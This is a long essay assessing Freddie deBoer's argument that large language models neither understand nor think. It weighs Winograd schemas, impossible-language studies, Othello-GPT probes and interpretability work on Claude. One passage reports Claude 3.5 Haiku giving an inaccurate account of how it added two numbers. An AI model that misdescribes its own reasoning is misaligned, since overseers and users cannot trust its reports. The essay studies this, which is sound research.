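# Freddie deBoer's argument that large language models do not understand or think

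## What does Freddie deBoer say language models lack?

Freddie deBoer is an American essayist who has argued since January 2023 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not understand the language they produce. He earned a doctorate in English from Purdue University in 2015 with a dissertation on writing assessment and educational testing, has taught in schools and colleges, and writes a newsletter on Substack. He claims no expertise in computing. He began *ChatGPT and Winograd's Dilemma* (January 2023) by conceding that what he does not know about artificial intelligence "could fill a vast ocean", and later in the essay he referred doubters to an expert's podcast interview. He does not use the models in his own writing because he finds their prose deficient and because he enjoys producing text, as he explained of the latter in *So is Everybody Giving Up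 On, Like... Doing Things?* (June 2025).

DeBoer says language models lack what he calls a theory of the world, meaning the connected knowledge of things, people and their roles that a person uses to work out what a sentence means. His plainest illustration is in *The Almond Butter Test* (April 2023). Nobody ever told deBoer what almond butter was, and he never looked it up. He knew that almonds and peanuts are both foods and that peanut butter comes from peanuts, so he concluded that almond butter must be the same sort of product. He also wrongly believed that almonds were legumes, as a reader pointed out under the essay, but this does little to weaken his argument because he grants that a theory of the world can lead a person astray. Someone who hears of shea butter might conclude by the same reasoning that it is something to eat. He argues that a person reaches a conclusion by reasoning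 from facts, while a language model only gets from words to other words.

### How a language model produces a sentence

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, after "She spread the almond butter on the", it might give "toast" a probability of 0.60, "bread" 0.25 and "table" 0.01, with the remaining 0.14 divided among all the other tokens (the numbers are invented). The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. If a full stop has a probability of 0.50 after "toast", the probability of that two-token ending is 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.30. To produce a long answer,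 the software repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times.

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Large models have many billions of them. During training, developers run the network over real text and adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. The error is about 0.5 if the next word was "toast", but about 4.6 if it was "table", which the network had given a very low probability. The larger error leads to a larger correction.

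A finished language model does not come with its training text. deBoer blurred this in April 2023, when he wrote of a model "looking at a database of proximal relationships between terms" and finding words in a vast training set. He was closer to right that summer, in an essay that the news site Truthdig co-published as *The Eternal Recurrence of Human Hubris*, where he wrote that the systems learn from repositories of information but are not repositories themselves.

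A model trained only to predict text continues documents and is not yet a chatbot. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answer is better. For many recent models, they add mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, and they reinforce whatever leads to a correct result. The model still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer simply estimate what a human author would have written next. deBoer's most recent description, in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* from around the start of February 2026, covers part of this training. He describes the model as choosing tokens that will make a response seem plausible to a user. That fits training on people's judgements well enough, but it leaves out training on problems whose answers are right or wrong regardless of what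 the user thinks.

### The essays and their five claims

deBoer made the argument in five main essays. In *ChatGPT and Winograd's Dilemma* he held that ChatGPT could work out who "they" are in a pair of sentences about a parade permit, but did so by association and without a theory of the world. *The Almond Butter Test* added that accurate output can never prove that a machine thinks. *AI, Ozymandias*, which RealClearBooks listed on 4 July 2023 and which is the essay Truthdig ran under its other title, compared the excitement over AI with the late Victorian belief that science was almost complete. In *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), a reply to the writers Scott Alexander and Yascha Mounk, deBoer denied that models reason at all and asked enthusiasts to show him a changed world instead of promising one. The 2026 essay answered a column by Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* about Moltbook,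 a forum where AI agents post messages to one another. The agents, deBoer wrote, "neither think nor feel", and a technology that really transformed life would need nobody to argue for it.

Five claims run through these essays, and he often makes several of them in a single paragraph:

- Language models work by statistical association.
- They do not think as humans do.
- They do not think at all.
- They therefore cannot do certain things.
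- Their effects on the world will be modest.

Getting from each claim to the next requires a further premise, so a reader can accept some and reject others. For instance, a pocket calculator can divide even though it does not think.

Of deBoer's claims, the one about association comes closest to describing how language models are built. In January 2023 he called ChatGPT's output the product of "an impossibly complicated matrix of associations", nearer to Google Translate than to a person using language. This is a fair description of what the first stage of training rewards, but it is a conjecture about what happens inside the network between reading the text and assigning the probabilities. He offers no examination of a network's workings to support it.

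DeBoer has better evidence that language models work differently from human minds. People learn from far less data. He observed that no one could listen to as much music as Google probably used to train its music generator, and he cited Noam Chomsky on how little a child needs to hear before learning to speak. In April 2023 he also argued that brains have to use energy efficiently because evolution selects against waste, while a company with a server farm faces no such pressure.

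DeBoer also borrowed an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose group at Indiana University wrote a program to solve jumble puzzles, in which the player rearranges letters into words. An ordinary program tries every arrangement and checks each against a dictionary. Hofstadter's program worked by trial and error, as a person might, and it was much slower and sometimes missed answers. DeBoer thought these flaws made it more human than the ordinary program. He concluded that the more enthusiasts boast about a system's speed and accuracy, the less human the system they are describing is.

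Readers of his earlier post had asked deBoer how he could know that people don't think the way the models do. He replied that ignorance about the brain should make everyone more sceptical of large claims for machines, and asked whether it was remotely plausible that he had consulted billions of word relationships to work out what almond butter was. In *AI, Ozymandias* he argued that natural selection took almost four billion years to produce thinking, while computer scientists have had about seventy years. That is a reason to expect failure, but not a very strong one, because engineers quickly built flying machines once they stopped copying birds.

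### The dolphin and the submarine

In January 2023, deBoer considered an old objection to this argument, that artificial intelligence need not work like a human brain, just as a submarine need not work like a dolphin. He was unimpressed, partly because human-like intelligence had been a goal of the field for many years, and calling it unimportant now looked to him like an admission of defeat. He also pointed out that dolphins turn faster than submarines, adapt better and need no pilot, and that people would like to know how dolphins swim for the sake of science. He saw the failures of AI as part of a larger failure to understand the mind, and he thought that nobody can replicate what they do not understand.

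These answers serve different purposes. DeBoer is right that a submarine is a poor guide to swimming, and a chatbot that gets the right answer by inhuman means may likewise teach psychologists very little about how people think. But for someone who wants to build a machine that can do intellectual work, the dolphin's advantages are a list of improvements to make. A submarine could be made to turn tightly and steer itself without becoming a dolphin.

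In April, deBoer wrote that answering a critic of AI by pointing to improving results is like answering someone who says a plane does not fly the way an eagle does by saying that the plane is faster. One reader agreed in the comments that models reason very differently from people, and doubted that they would ever surpass us, but thought the question worth asking was whether a machine might become better than humans at creating new things and acting on the physical world. That question is about performance, as when we compare how fast a plane and an eagle go or how much they carry, so the number of things models get right is the right evidence to look at.

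It is a good reply. It doesn't challenge deBoer's claim about likeness, but it weakens the stronger claim that models do not think, because the plane in his own example does fly, though differently from an eagle. If thinking resembles flying in this respect, then showing that a model works differently from a brain does not show that it has no thoughts.

### From "not like us" to "not at all"

DeBoer has nonetheless come to emphasize the stronger claim. In January 2023 he mostly objected that models do not think like humans. He called ChatGPT an advance, but said that work on a machine that thinks the way a human thinks "remains in its infancy". Three months later he was already writing that models do not "understand" at all, so his emphasis changed more than his view. In 2025 he wrote that "LLMs don't reason" and that they contain no mental space in which reasoning could happen. In 2026 he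 wrote that "we know the answer" to whether the agents of Moltbook think or feel.

DeBoer's confidence grew much faster than his evidence. His 2026 account of how the models work is essentially the one he gave in 2023. He defends the phrase "stochastic parrot", a critics' name for systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning, by contrasting models with people. However human thinking works, he writes, it does not work by digesting enormous datasets and emitting one token at a time. If this is true, it supports the claim that models do not think as humans do, but it supports the claim that they do not think at all only if the human way of thinking is the only one. In *AI, Ozymandias* he had treated a similar question as open, asking whether anything but an organic brain can think like one.

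He has also cited the models' own answers as evidence. In 2023 he told readers who doubted him to ask ChatGPT, and in 2025 he reported that models usually deny that they can reason, and wondered why they would lie if they were so smart. On his own theory these answers are worthless as evidence. If a model only produces likely strings of words, then whether it says it can reason doesn't show whether it can.

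### Abilities and effects

deBoer has been less consistent about what follows for the models' abilities. The Dall-E image generator had failed to draw what he asked for in April 2023, and he put the failure down to its having nothing inside that could notice the mistake. Yet he expected later versions to get such pictures right, and insisted that this "would not change the underlying reality at all". Taken at its word, that puts the question of thinking beyond the reach of any performance test.

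In 2025, deBoer argued instead from the models' performance. ChatGPT had lost at chess to a 1970s video game console, and he said this was because "it literally cannot reason". In a footnote, he described a future in which the technology disappoints and models still cannot reason robustly, understand causality, plan for the long term or manipulate physical systems. He presented this future as plausible rather than certain, but said that leading experts would confirm those limits. The 2026 essay describes another such failure, in which a model placed a pool hall for patients at a high-security psychiatric hospital, in the basement of a building that does not exist.

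ChatGPT's loss at chess shows only that it played badly. People who reason well lose at chess every day, and nobody, deBoer included, believes that the console that beat ChatGPT can think. One could still argue that failures should count for more than successes, because imitation can produce a right answer without understanding, while a gross blunder suggests that there was no understanding. The claims about planning and causality are more useful than the claim about thinking in at least one way, because a test can show them to be wrong.

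DeBoer came late to his forecast that language models will have modest effects, and he has not held it consistently. In the summer of 2023 he called the new systems "ordinary human tools", but he also said they might be transformative and make many jobs obsolete. In *Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet* (May 2024) he doubted that they would change the world, but then predicted that software would take over people's decisions about what to buy and might spread from there into government, which would be a large effect. In the 2025 footnote he expected less, predicting better search, autocomplete and help for programmers, but no revolution. He has since offered Scott Alexander a wager, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, that the economy will stay basically normal through February 2029.

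The bet will not settle whether models think, because a technology can change human life without having a theory of the world. DeBoer's examples of technologies that truly changed human life are indoor plumbing, cars and electricity, and in 2025 he cited the economist Ha-Joon Chang's view that the washing machine did more for the economy than the internet.

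## Why does he think a pronoun puzzle shows the need for understanding?

In *ChatGPT and Winograd's Dilemma*, deBoer considers who "they" refers to in the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Nearly everyone picks the group, but changing "advocated" to "feared" leads nearly everyone to pick the committee instead. He calls this choice coindexing, a linguistics term for marking which noun a pronoun refers to.

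The two sentences have the same structure and their verbs do the same grammatical job, so grammar cannot explain why readers interpret the pronoun differently in each. DeBoer concludes that readers use what they know about committees, protest groups and permits. He argues that a machine that truly understood language would have to be as certain about the pronoun as an ordinary speaker, which would require the same knowledge. Other sentences would require knowledge of other things, such as apples, honor, schadenfreude, love and paradox, so he concludes that the machine would need a theory of the world.

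DeBoer grants that ChatGPT passes this test "with flying colors", and that for many practical purposes this is enough. But he denies that it passes by understanding, because he says it works by association and has nowhere to hold a theory of the world.

This concession damages the argument. DeBoer had just said that a machine must know about committees to be as sure of the pronoun as a person is. If ChatGPT was that sure and knew nothing about committees, he was wrong about what the task requires. He could claim only that people use knowledge to settle the pronoun, which is very likely true, but then the puzzle would be evidence about how people read, not about what a machine needs. Or he could say that ChatGPT did not really pass, perhaps because these famous sentences were in its training text.

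### What comes from Chomsky and what from Winograd

DeBoer introduces the puzzle with Noam Chomsky's principle that a sentence's grammaticality is independent of its meaning. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, while "gave Bob apples I two" is ungrammatical but easy to follow. If grammar is independent of meaning, we can't use it to work out who feared violence, and deBoer writes that an old-school syntactician would simply call the sentence ambiguous. But someone could accept Chomsky's principle and still think that word associations settle what the pronoun refers to. The claim that the puzzle requires knowledge of the world comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained the original pair of sentences, about city councilmen and demonstrators.

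Grammar influences readers more than deBoer's account suggests. Davis (2022), in *Pragmatic constraints and pronoun reference disambiguation*, discusses a version from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence." Only the wording has changed, but readers now generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators. Davis attributes this to a preference for parallel structure, which is strong enough here to override what is plausible. The objection does not undermine deBoer's pair, because both of its sentences have the same form and this preference would push readers towards the same noun in each.

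Chomsky devised the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in 1957 and compared it with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would reject both equally, although only the second is ungrammatical.

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) shows where this still holds and where it fails. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common. But when GPT-2 only has to choose between "is" and "are" after an opening such as "The keys to the cabinet", it nearly always does well. In one set of test sentences, it preferred the correct verb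 every time after a plural subject and 79% of the time after a singular one. People score 85% on the task. Statistical learning can evidently pick up a good deal of grammar, more than Chomsky's argument allowed.

### Chomsky's own case against ChatGPT

Chomsky's own criticism of ChatGPT is about how it learns language, and does not use Winograd's puzzle. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay from March 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) objected that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". On Chomsky's theory, children can learn a language from very little evidence because they are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn. A program that learns anything would lack whatever makes children good at learning language.

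Chomsky and his colleagues also objected that the programs predict without explaining. Anyone can predict that an apple will fall when you let go of it. An explanation adds that any such object would fall because of gravity, and that without gravity the apple would have stayed where it was. They wrote that a program with no explanation of English syntax may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to people. They printed a long conversation with ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable, but they reported no test of the sentence about John.

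Other researchers have tested the claim about languages. Linguists generally hold that the rules of human languages depend on how words group into phrases, and that no language has a rule such as "put the verb's ending four words after the verb". In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) altered English text using rules like this and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch five times on each version. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Normal English, or a version very close to it, always had the lowest perplexity, though the gap was tiny for the counting rules.

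Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tried the same method on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They took 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each, altered it in six ways, and trained a GPT-2 model on every version. Averaged over the course of training, the real language was easier than the impossible one in 28 of the 54 comparisons. Coin tosses would give 27 on average, and would land at least as far from 27 as this result 89% of the time. Swapping neighbouring words made a language harder in eight cases out of nine, while reversing whole sentences did so in only two.

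This supports Chomsky, at least for GPT-2. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently, and that their results might differ from those of Kallini and colleagues because they split text into tokens and set up the training differently. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) also dispute what Kallini and colleagues' result meant. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, they point out that the versions GPT-2 had the most trouble learning were scrambled, some at random, and that any learner would struggle with those. They think the relevant versions are the ones it learned almost as easily as English.

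Futrell and Mahowald replied in 2026 that every altered version in the earlier experiment was harder to learn than English. They believe the models have a learning bias toward patterns in which words that help predict each other are close together, and that this bias suits human language. The results from nine languages make the bias look less dependable than they suggest. But they also argue that, however the experiments come out, a model can teach linguists something even if it can learn impossible languages. They cite a 2003 study in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as real Italian.

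I find the second answer persuasive, and it matters for deBoer too.

Someone who could also learn to speak English backwards would not understand ordinary English any less. If Chomsky is right about impossible languages, that is further evidence that models learn differently from people, but it doesn't show that they lack understanding.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Winograd's example became a formal test in 2011, when the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", in which "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase.

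Levesque's rules were meant to prevent shortcuts. He disallowed a pair about women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant. He also disallowed one about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. A program would see only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing would score about 50%, compared with around 95% for people.

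For several years the test looked very hard. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and that the best got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. Language models then did much better. In May 2019 one from Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his co-workers scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group's had scored 90.1%. One researcher had predicted in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably crack the problem, and Douglas Hofstadter had warned that engineers would do it without solving the problem of understanding.

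Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who developed the challenge with Levesque, co-wrote that history, and they agree that the warnings were right because some of the sentences allowed shortcuts. In 37 of the 273, simple word associations reveal the answer. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, which suggests the roof because people repair roofs more often than trees. Other researchers found that scores fell substantially when they tightened the scoring and removed clues of this kind, although they studied only models with special training on such problems.

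Kocijan and colleagues also admit they were wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to work out a pronoun, a machine would have to use it too. DeBoer makes the same assumption when he says what a machine needs in order to be certain about the committee. Their conclusion supports his view that passing the test does not prove understanding, but it removes his reason for thinking that the puzzle requires it. They also wrote that there was little evidence of consistent common sense in language models, but they were judging the systems of the time, so we cannot apply that judgement to those of 2026.

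### Steel, Styrofoam and newer models

One of deBoer's readers commented under the essay on 12 January 2023 that ChatGPT had succeeded only because it had encountered the answer before, and that it would fail on a new schema. The reader gave an example from the social network Mastodon, "The ball broke the table because it was made of steel", in which "steel" can be replaced with "Styrofoam". A steel ball might break a table but a Styrofoam ball would not, so "it" should refer to the table in the Styrofoam version. ChatGPT chose the ball both times.

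That is the kind of failure the test is meant to reveal, because a program that ignores the crucial word will always get one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong. But it was a single informal test, and the schema was not very new, since Levesque had used a nearly identical one about a large ball that crashes through a table. If ChatGPT was relying on memory, it got the answer wrong despite having a close match available.

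Larger test sets better show how models have done since. WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 problems that paid online workers wrote on Levesque's pattern, was meant to be harder to pass by association. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists scores of 94% for people and 87.5% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months after the reader's test. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the problems. In one problem, a bottle and a toy fall and a child screams, and the text continues, "Since he was full, it stopped his crying." The workers agreed that "it" was the bottle, but Davis thinks the sentence is impossible English.

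More recent studies give mixed evidence. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that models which do well on Winograd schemas, mainly from Meta's Llama family, do poorly on other collections of pronouns, including ones from ordinary writing. We would expect this if they had learned something narrower than the ability to follow a text. But Gautam (2026) compared six models with versions trained to reason step by step, and the reasoning versions did significantly better on all six sets of pronoun problems. Both studies used open models much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. Neither settles how those systems would do on schemas written after their training ended, which is the test needed to address the reader's objection.

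### What a pass can show

If such a system got all the new schemas right, deBoer could still say that it had done so by association, as he said of ChatGPT. But if he would have counted failure as evidence against understanding, he has to count success as at least some evidence for it. This follows from the rules of probability. The probability we give to a system's understanding before a test must be the average of the probabilities we would give it after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, so if a failure would lower it, a pass must raise it.

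A pass and a failure need not be equally strong evidence. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that a system understands. If it does, it would answer a schema correctly 95% of the time, and if it doesn't, it would guess and be right half the time. A correct answer then raises the probability of understanding to about 66%, and a wrong one lowers it to 9%. But if a system without understanding could get 90% of the answers right by association alone, a correct answer raises the probability only to 51%, while a wrong one still lowers it to 33%. So deBoer can reasonably treat a pass as very weak evidence and a failure as stronger evidence, but he cannot treat a pass as no evidence at all.

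A better test would be harder to pass by association. Kocijan and colleagues suggest longer and more open-ended tasks, such as answering questions about a whole document in the model's own words or carrying out a new task from instructions. They note that the facts about size needed to interpret the trophy sentence are the same ones a person uses to pack a car or program a robot that loads boxes. A system that could use those facts in all these ways would be harder to dismiss than one that could only work out what a pronoun refers to.

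DeBoer might reply that we don't need a test because we already know how language models work. That reply would be consistent, but it would make the permit sentences and the Styrofoam table irrelevant to his case. He would then have to show that a system built to predict the next word cannot understand what it reads, however well it answers.

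## Does predicting the next word rule out thinking?

DeBoer tries to show that it does in *The Rage of the AI Guy* and in his 2026 essay on Moltbook. His argument has four premises:

- A language model only picks likely tokens, using statistical associations from its training text.
- It picks them one at a time, without knowing how its sentence will end.
- It has no "mental space" in which it could reason.
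- Human thought does not work in this way.

DeBoer concludes that models do not think, and that critics are right to call them stochastic parrots. Yascha Mounk had complained that people use the phrase to dismiss what models can do. DeBoer replied that "it doesn't matter what LLMs can do" because the phrase describes how they work.

Like his 2023 remark about Dall-E, this reply makes the argument impossible to refute with performance tests, because however good an answer is, the model still produced it by picking tokens. This kind of argument is legitimate in principle. A recording of a physics lecture may contain no mistakes, but we know the recorder understands no physics because we know how recorders work. However, deBoer doesn't argue this way consistently, since a few sentences later he brings up a performance failure, ChatGPT's loss at chess.

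The argument also depends on whether deBoer is right about what happens inside a network. Researchers can read every number in an open network as it computes, change some of them, and see how its output changes. These experiments can provide some evidence about whether a model only makes associations, whether it looks ahead, and whether anything in it resembles reasoning.

### Is it only association?

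In *The Almond Butter Test*, deBoer wrote that ChatGPT has the word "fact" in its data, but that every connection from it leads to "just another word". A reader disagreed in the comments, writing that GPT-3 takes up about 800 gigabytes and cannot consult its training text when it answers, so it must have compressed that text. The reader argued that the only realistic way to compress so much is to build abstractions, which amount to a theory of the world.

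Arithmetic shows why this is plausible. A network could store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, or it could learn a method of adding, which takes less room and works for sums that weren't in its training data. But 800 gigabytes would hold the text of several hundred thousand novels, so a model has plenty of room to memorise too. The reader also granted that GPT's theories were probably about language and not the physical world. The argument makes it likely that a model contains something more compact than a list of word associations, but we can't work out from it what that something is.

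In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They searched for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable concept. When the model adds 36 and 59, some features represent an approximate total, near 92, while others represent the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two to get 95.

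The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised table, which sounds like association. But it is also active where nobody has written a sum, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. DeBoer could still call this association, but association would then include working out that a citation calls for addition and doing the addition.

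In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander makes the more general reply that the stochastic parrot view confuses the process that built a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training rewards a network for predicting tokens, but we cannot infer from this how the network predicts them.

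His example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a curve that twists through six dimensions. Roughly speaking, it then rotates the curve to compare that position with the line's expected length. The task is pure next-token prediction, but the method looks nothing like checking which token usually follows the last one.

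Alexander also argues that people are predictors, because according to one theory the brain learns by constantly guessing what its senses will detect next. This is a better answer to deBoer's premise about human thought than the claim that people consult billions of texts, which deBoer had found easy to ridicule. But the theory may turn out to be wrong, and Alexander calls the likeness close but not exact. His point about evolution doesn't depend on this theory, but it doesn't show that models think, since evolution also produced things that don't think, such as oak trees.

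### A board inside the network

The best-known counterexample to deBoer's claim that a model has nowhere to keep a theory of the world comes from the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap, so the legal moves change constantly. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves alone, without ever showing it a board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives its size as 25 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has.

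In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple program that reads information out of a network's activity, to work out what was on each square, and it made few errors. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that even simpler probes have since recovered the whole board with over 99% accuracy.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal board without changing the list of moves. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) rightly treats this as strong evidence that the network uses its board to choose moves.

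Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, and these experiments are now three years old. Researchers have since found similar representations in networks that play chess, and an orderly internal map of places and dates in Llama-2, a general language model from Meta. The debate continues, but *MetaOthello* (2026) describes growing agreement that "world model" here means an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data.

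That definition requires much less than deBoer does. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) acknowledges that the clearest evidence comes from artificial or highly structured settings, where researchers know the true state and can check whether a model represents it. Nobody can write down the true state of a town committee in the same way. A model may also fail to use what it represents. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that models may be unable to use representations they build from a prompt in later predictions, though the paper's title indicates that a few worked examples can get them to do so.

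The Othello experiments refute the general claim that a system trained on tokens can't have a model of anything beyond those tokens, but they don't show that a chatbot has the connected knowledge of foods, people and permits that deBoer has in mind.

### Where could reasoning happen?

DeBoer doesn't explain what a "mental space" would be. If he means a place to work out an intermediate result before answering, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have one. Lindsey and colleagues prompted it with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found features for Texas between the prompt and the answer, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

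This is close to what deBoer did with almond butter, when he combined two things he knew to reach a third. The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skipped the intermediate step of Texas, so the model was using association and two-step reasoning at the same time.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a stronger argument for deBoer's premise, which Kambhampati and colleagues made in 2024. They argued that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps before producing each token, and a hard problem may need many more.

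This limits what a model can work out without writing anything down. But a model that writes 1,000 tokens of intermediate steps before its answer runs its network 1,000 times. Each run can use what the earlier ones wrote, much as people doing long division on paper use the steps they have already written.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In 2026, deBoer implied that people know how a sentence will end while they are saying its first word and that models do not, a claim researchers can test.

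Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the study, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

Individual neurons in a network are hard to interpret, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced which of them had led to "rabbit". This led them back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line.

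The copy is imperfect, so the researchers checked the result by changing the activity of Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. They also took 25 random poems and inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The new line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases, and the model often rewrote the whole line to lead to that word. For example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

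So Claude sometimes has a last word in mind, or something that works like one, before it writes the first. It is less clear how often this happens. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their copy of it missed some of the plans. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes.

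Later studies of models that anyone can download differ on how common this is. Maar and colleagues tested 23 such models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They altered each model's activity at the end of a poem's first line to push it towards a different rhyme. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, and they concluded that such planning is universal.

Ma and Rui (2026) found a narrower result in *Where's the Plan?*. They copied a network's activity at the line break in one poem into its processing of another poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Google's Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in every other model they tested. Those models kept referring back to the last word of the first line.

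A model can look back at "fright" when it produces a rhyme without having chosen "night" in advance. Most of the models in the larger study responded to changes made at that last word of the line but not to changes made at the line break. Much of their planning may therefore be of this weaker kind.

Models show less sign of planning in ordinary prose. Ma and Rui tried to use a network's activity to predict what it would write eight tokens later, and did no better than they could have using word frequencies alone. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that larger Qwen-3 models write "an" because "accountant" is coming next, but that even these models seldom plan far ahead. Both studies used models much weaker than the best of 2026.

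DeBoer is therefore wrong about Claude's couplets, and may be roughly right about how smaller models write prose. But he overestimates people, who often start a sentence without knowing how they will finish it.

These experiments don't show that a model understands what a rabbit is. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), even Cappelen and Dever, philosophers who believe that ChatGPT has a mind, urge caution here. They point out that when part of an image-recognition network responds to pictures that look like dogs' snouts, the researcher supplies the word "snout". Similarly, if the neurons that lit up whenever you thought of Aristotle happened to form the shape of Argentina, you would not be thinking about Argentina.

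The same doubt applies to the features that Anthropic labelled "Texas" and "rabbit". The experiments that swapped features weaken that doubt by showing that the Texas feature has some of the effects that a thought of Texas would have, but they can't show that it is a thought.

### What models say about themselves

DeBoer cites the models' denials that they can reason as evidence, but these denials could be false without being lies. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Its features, however, showed the same rough estimate and last-digit table as before.

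The researchers explain that a model learns to add in one way and learns to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text. Its answers about its own reasoning are unreliable for the same reason. Developers also train chatbots on what to say about themselves, so a company could change a model's answer to "Can you reason?" without changing how well it reasons.

Models' answers do not always support deBoer's view. When Cappelen and Dever asked Claude whether it wanted anything besides answering questions, it listed five things, one of which was to understand. Someone who accepts ChatGPT's denial would need a reason to reject Claude's list.

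### Do the words mean anything?

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) develop a more careful version of deBoer's conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

They imagine a woman called Sita who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she has said something false, although her words could be a true description of what is there. Her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about.

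Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages. Sita's intention can be implicit. It is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has even this much. The software that splits text into tokens gives "bat" the same number whether it means the animal or the club, and training teaches the network only which tokens go together. Readers supply the meaning, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, and they accept that people can learn from it.

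Their point about "bat" holds for the token when it enters the network, but the network then combines it with information from the surrounding words. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude used many of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave an opposite of "hot" in each language. This result is hard to explain if the model has learned only which tokens tend to appear together.

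Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a good reply by imagining a community that uses all the words of English in the same order as we do, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would be identical to one trained on ours, so nothing inside the model can settle what its words refer to.

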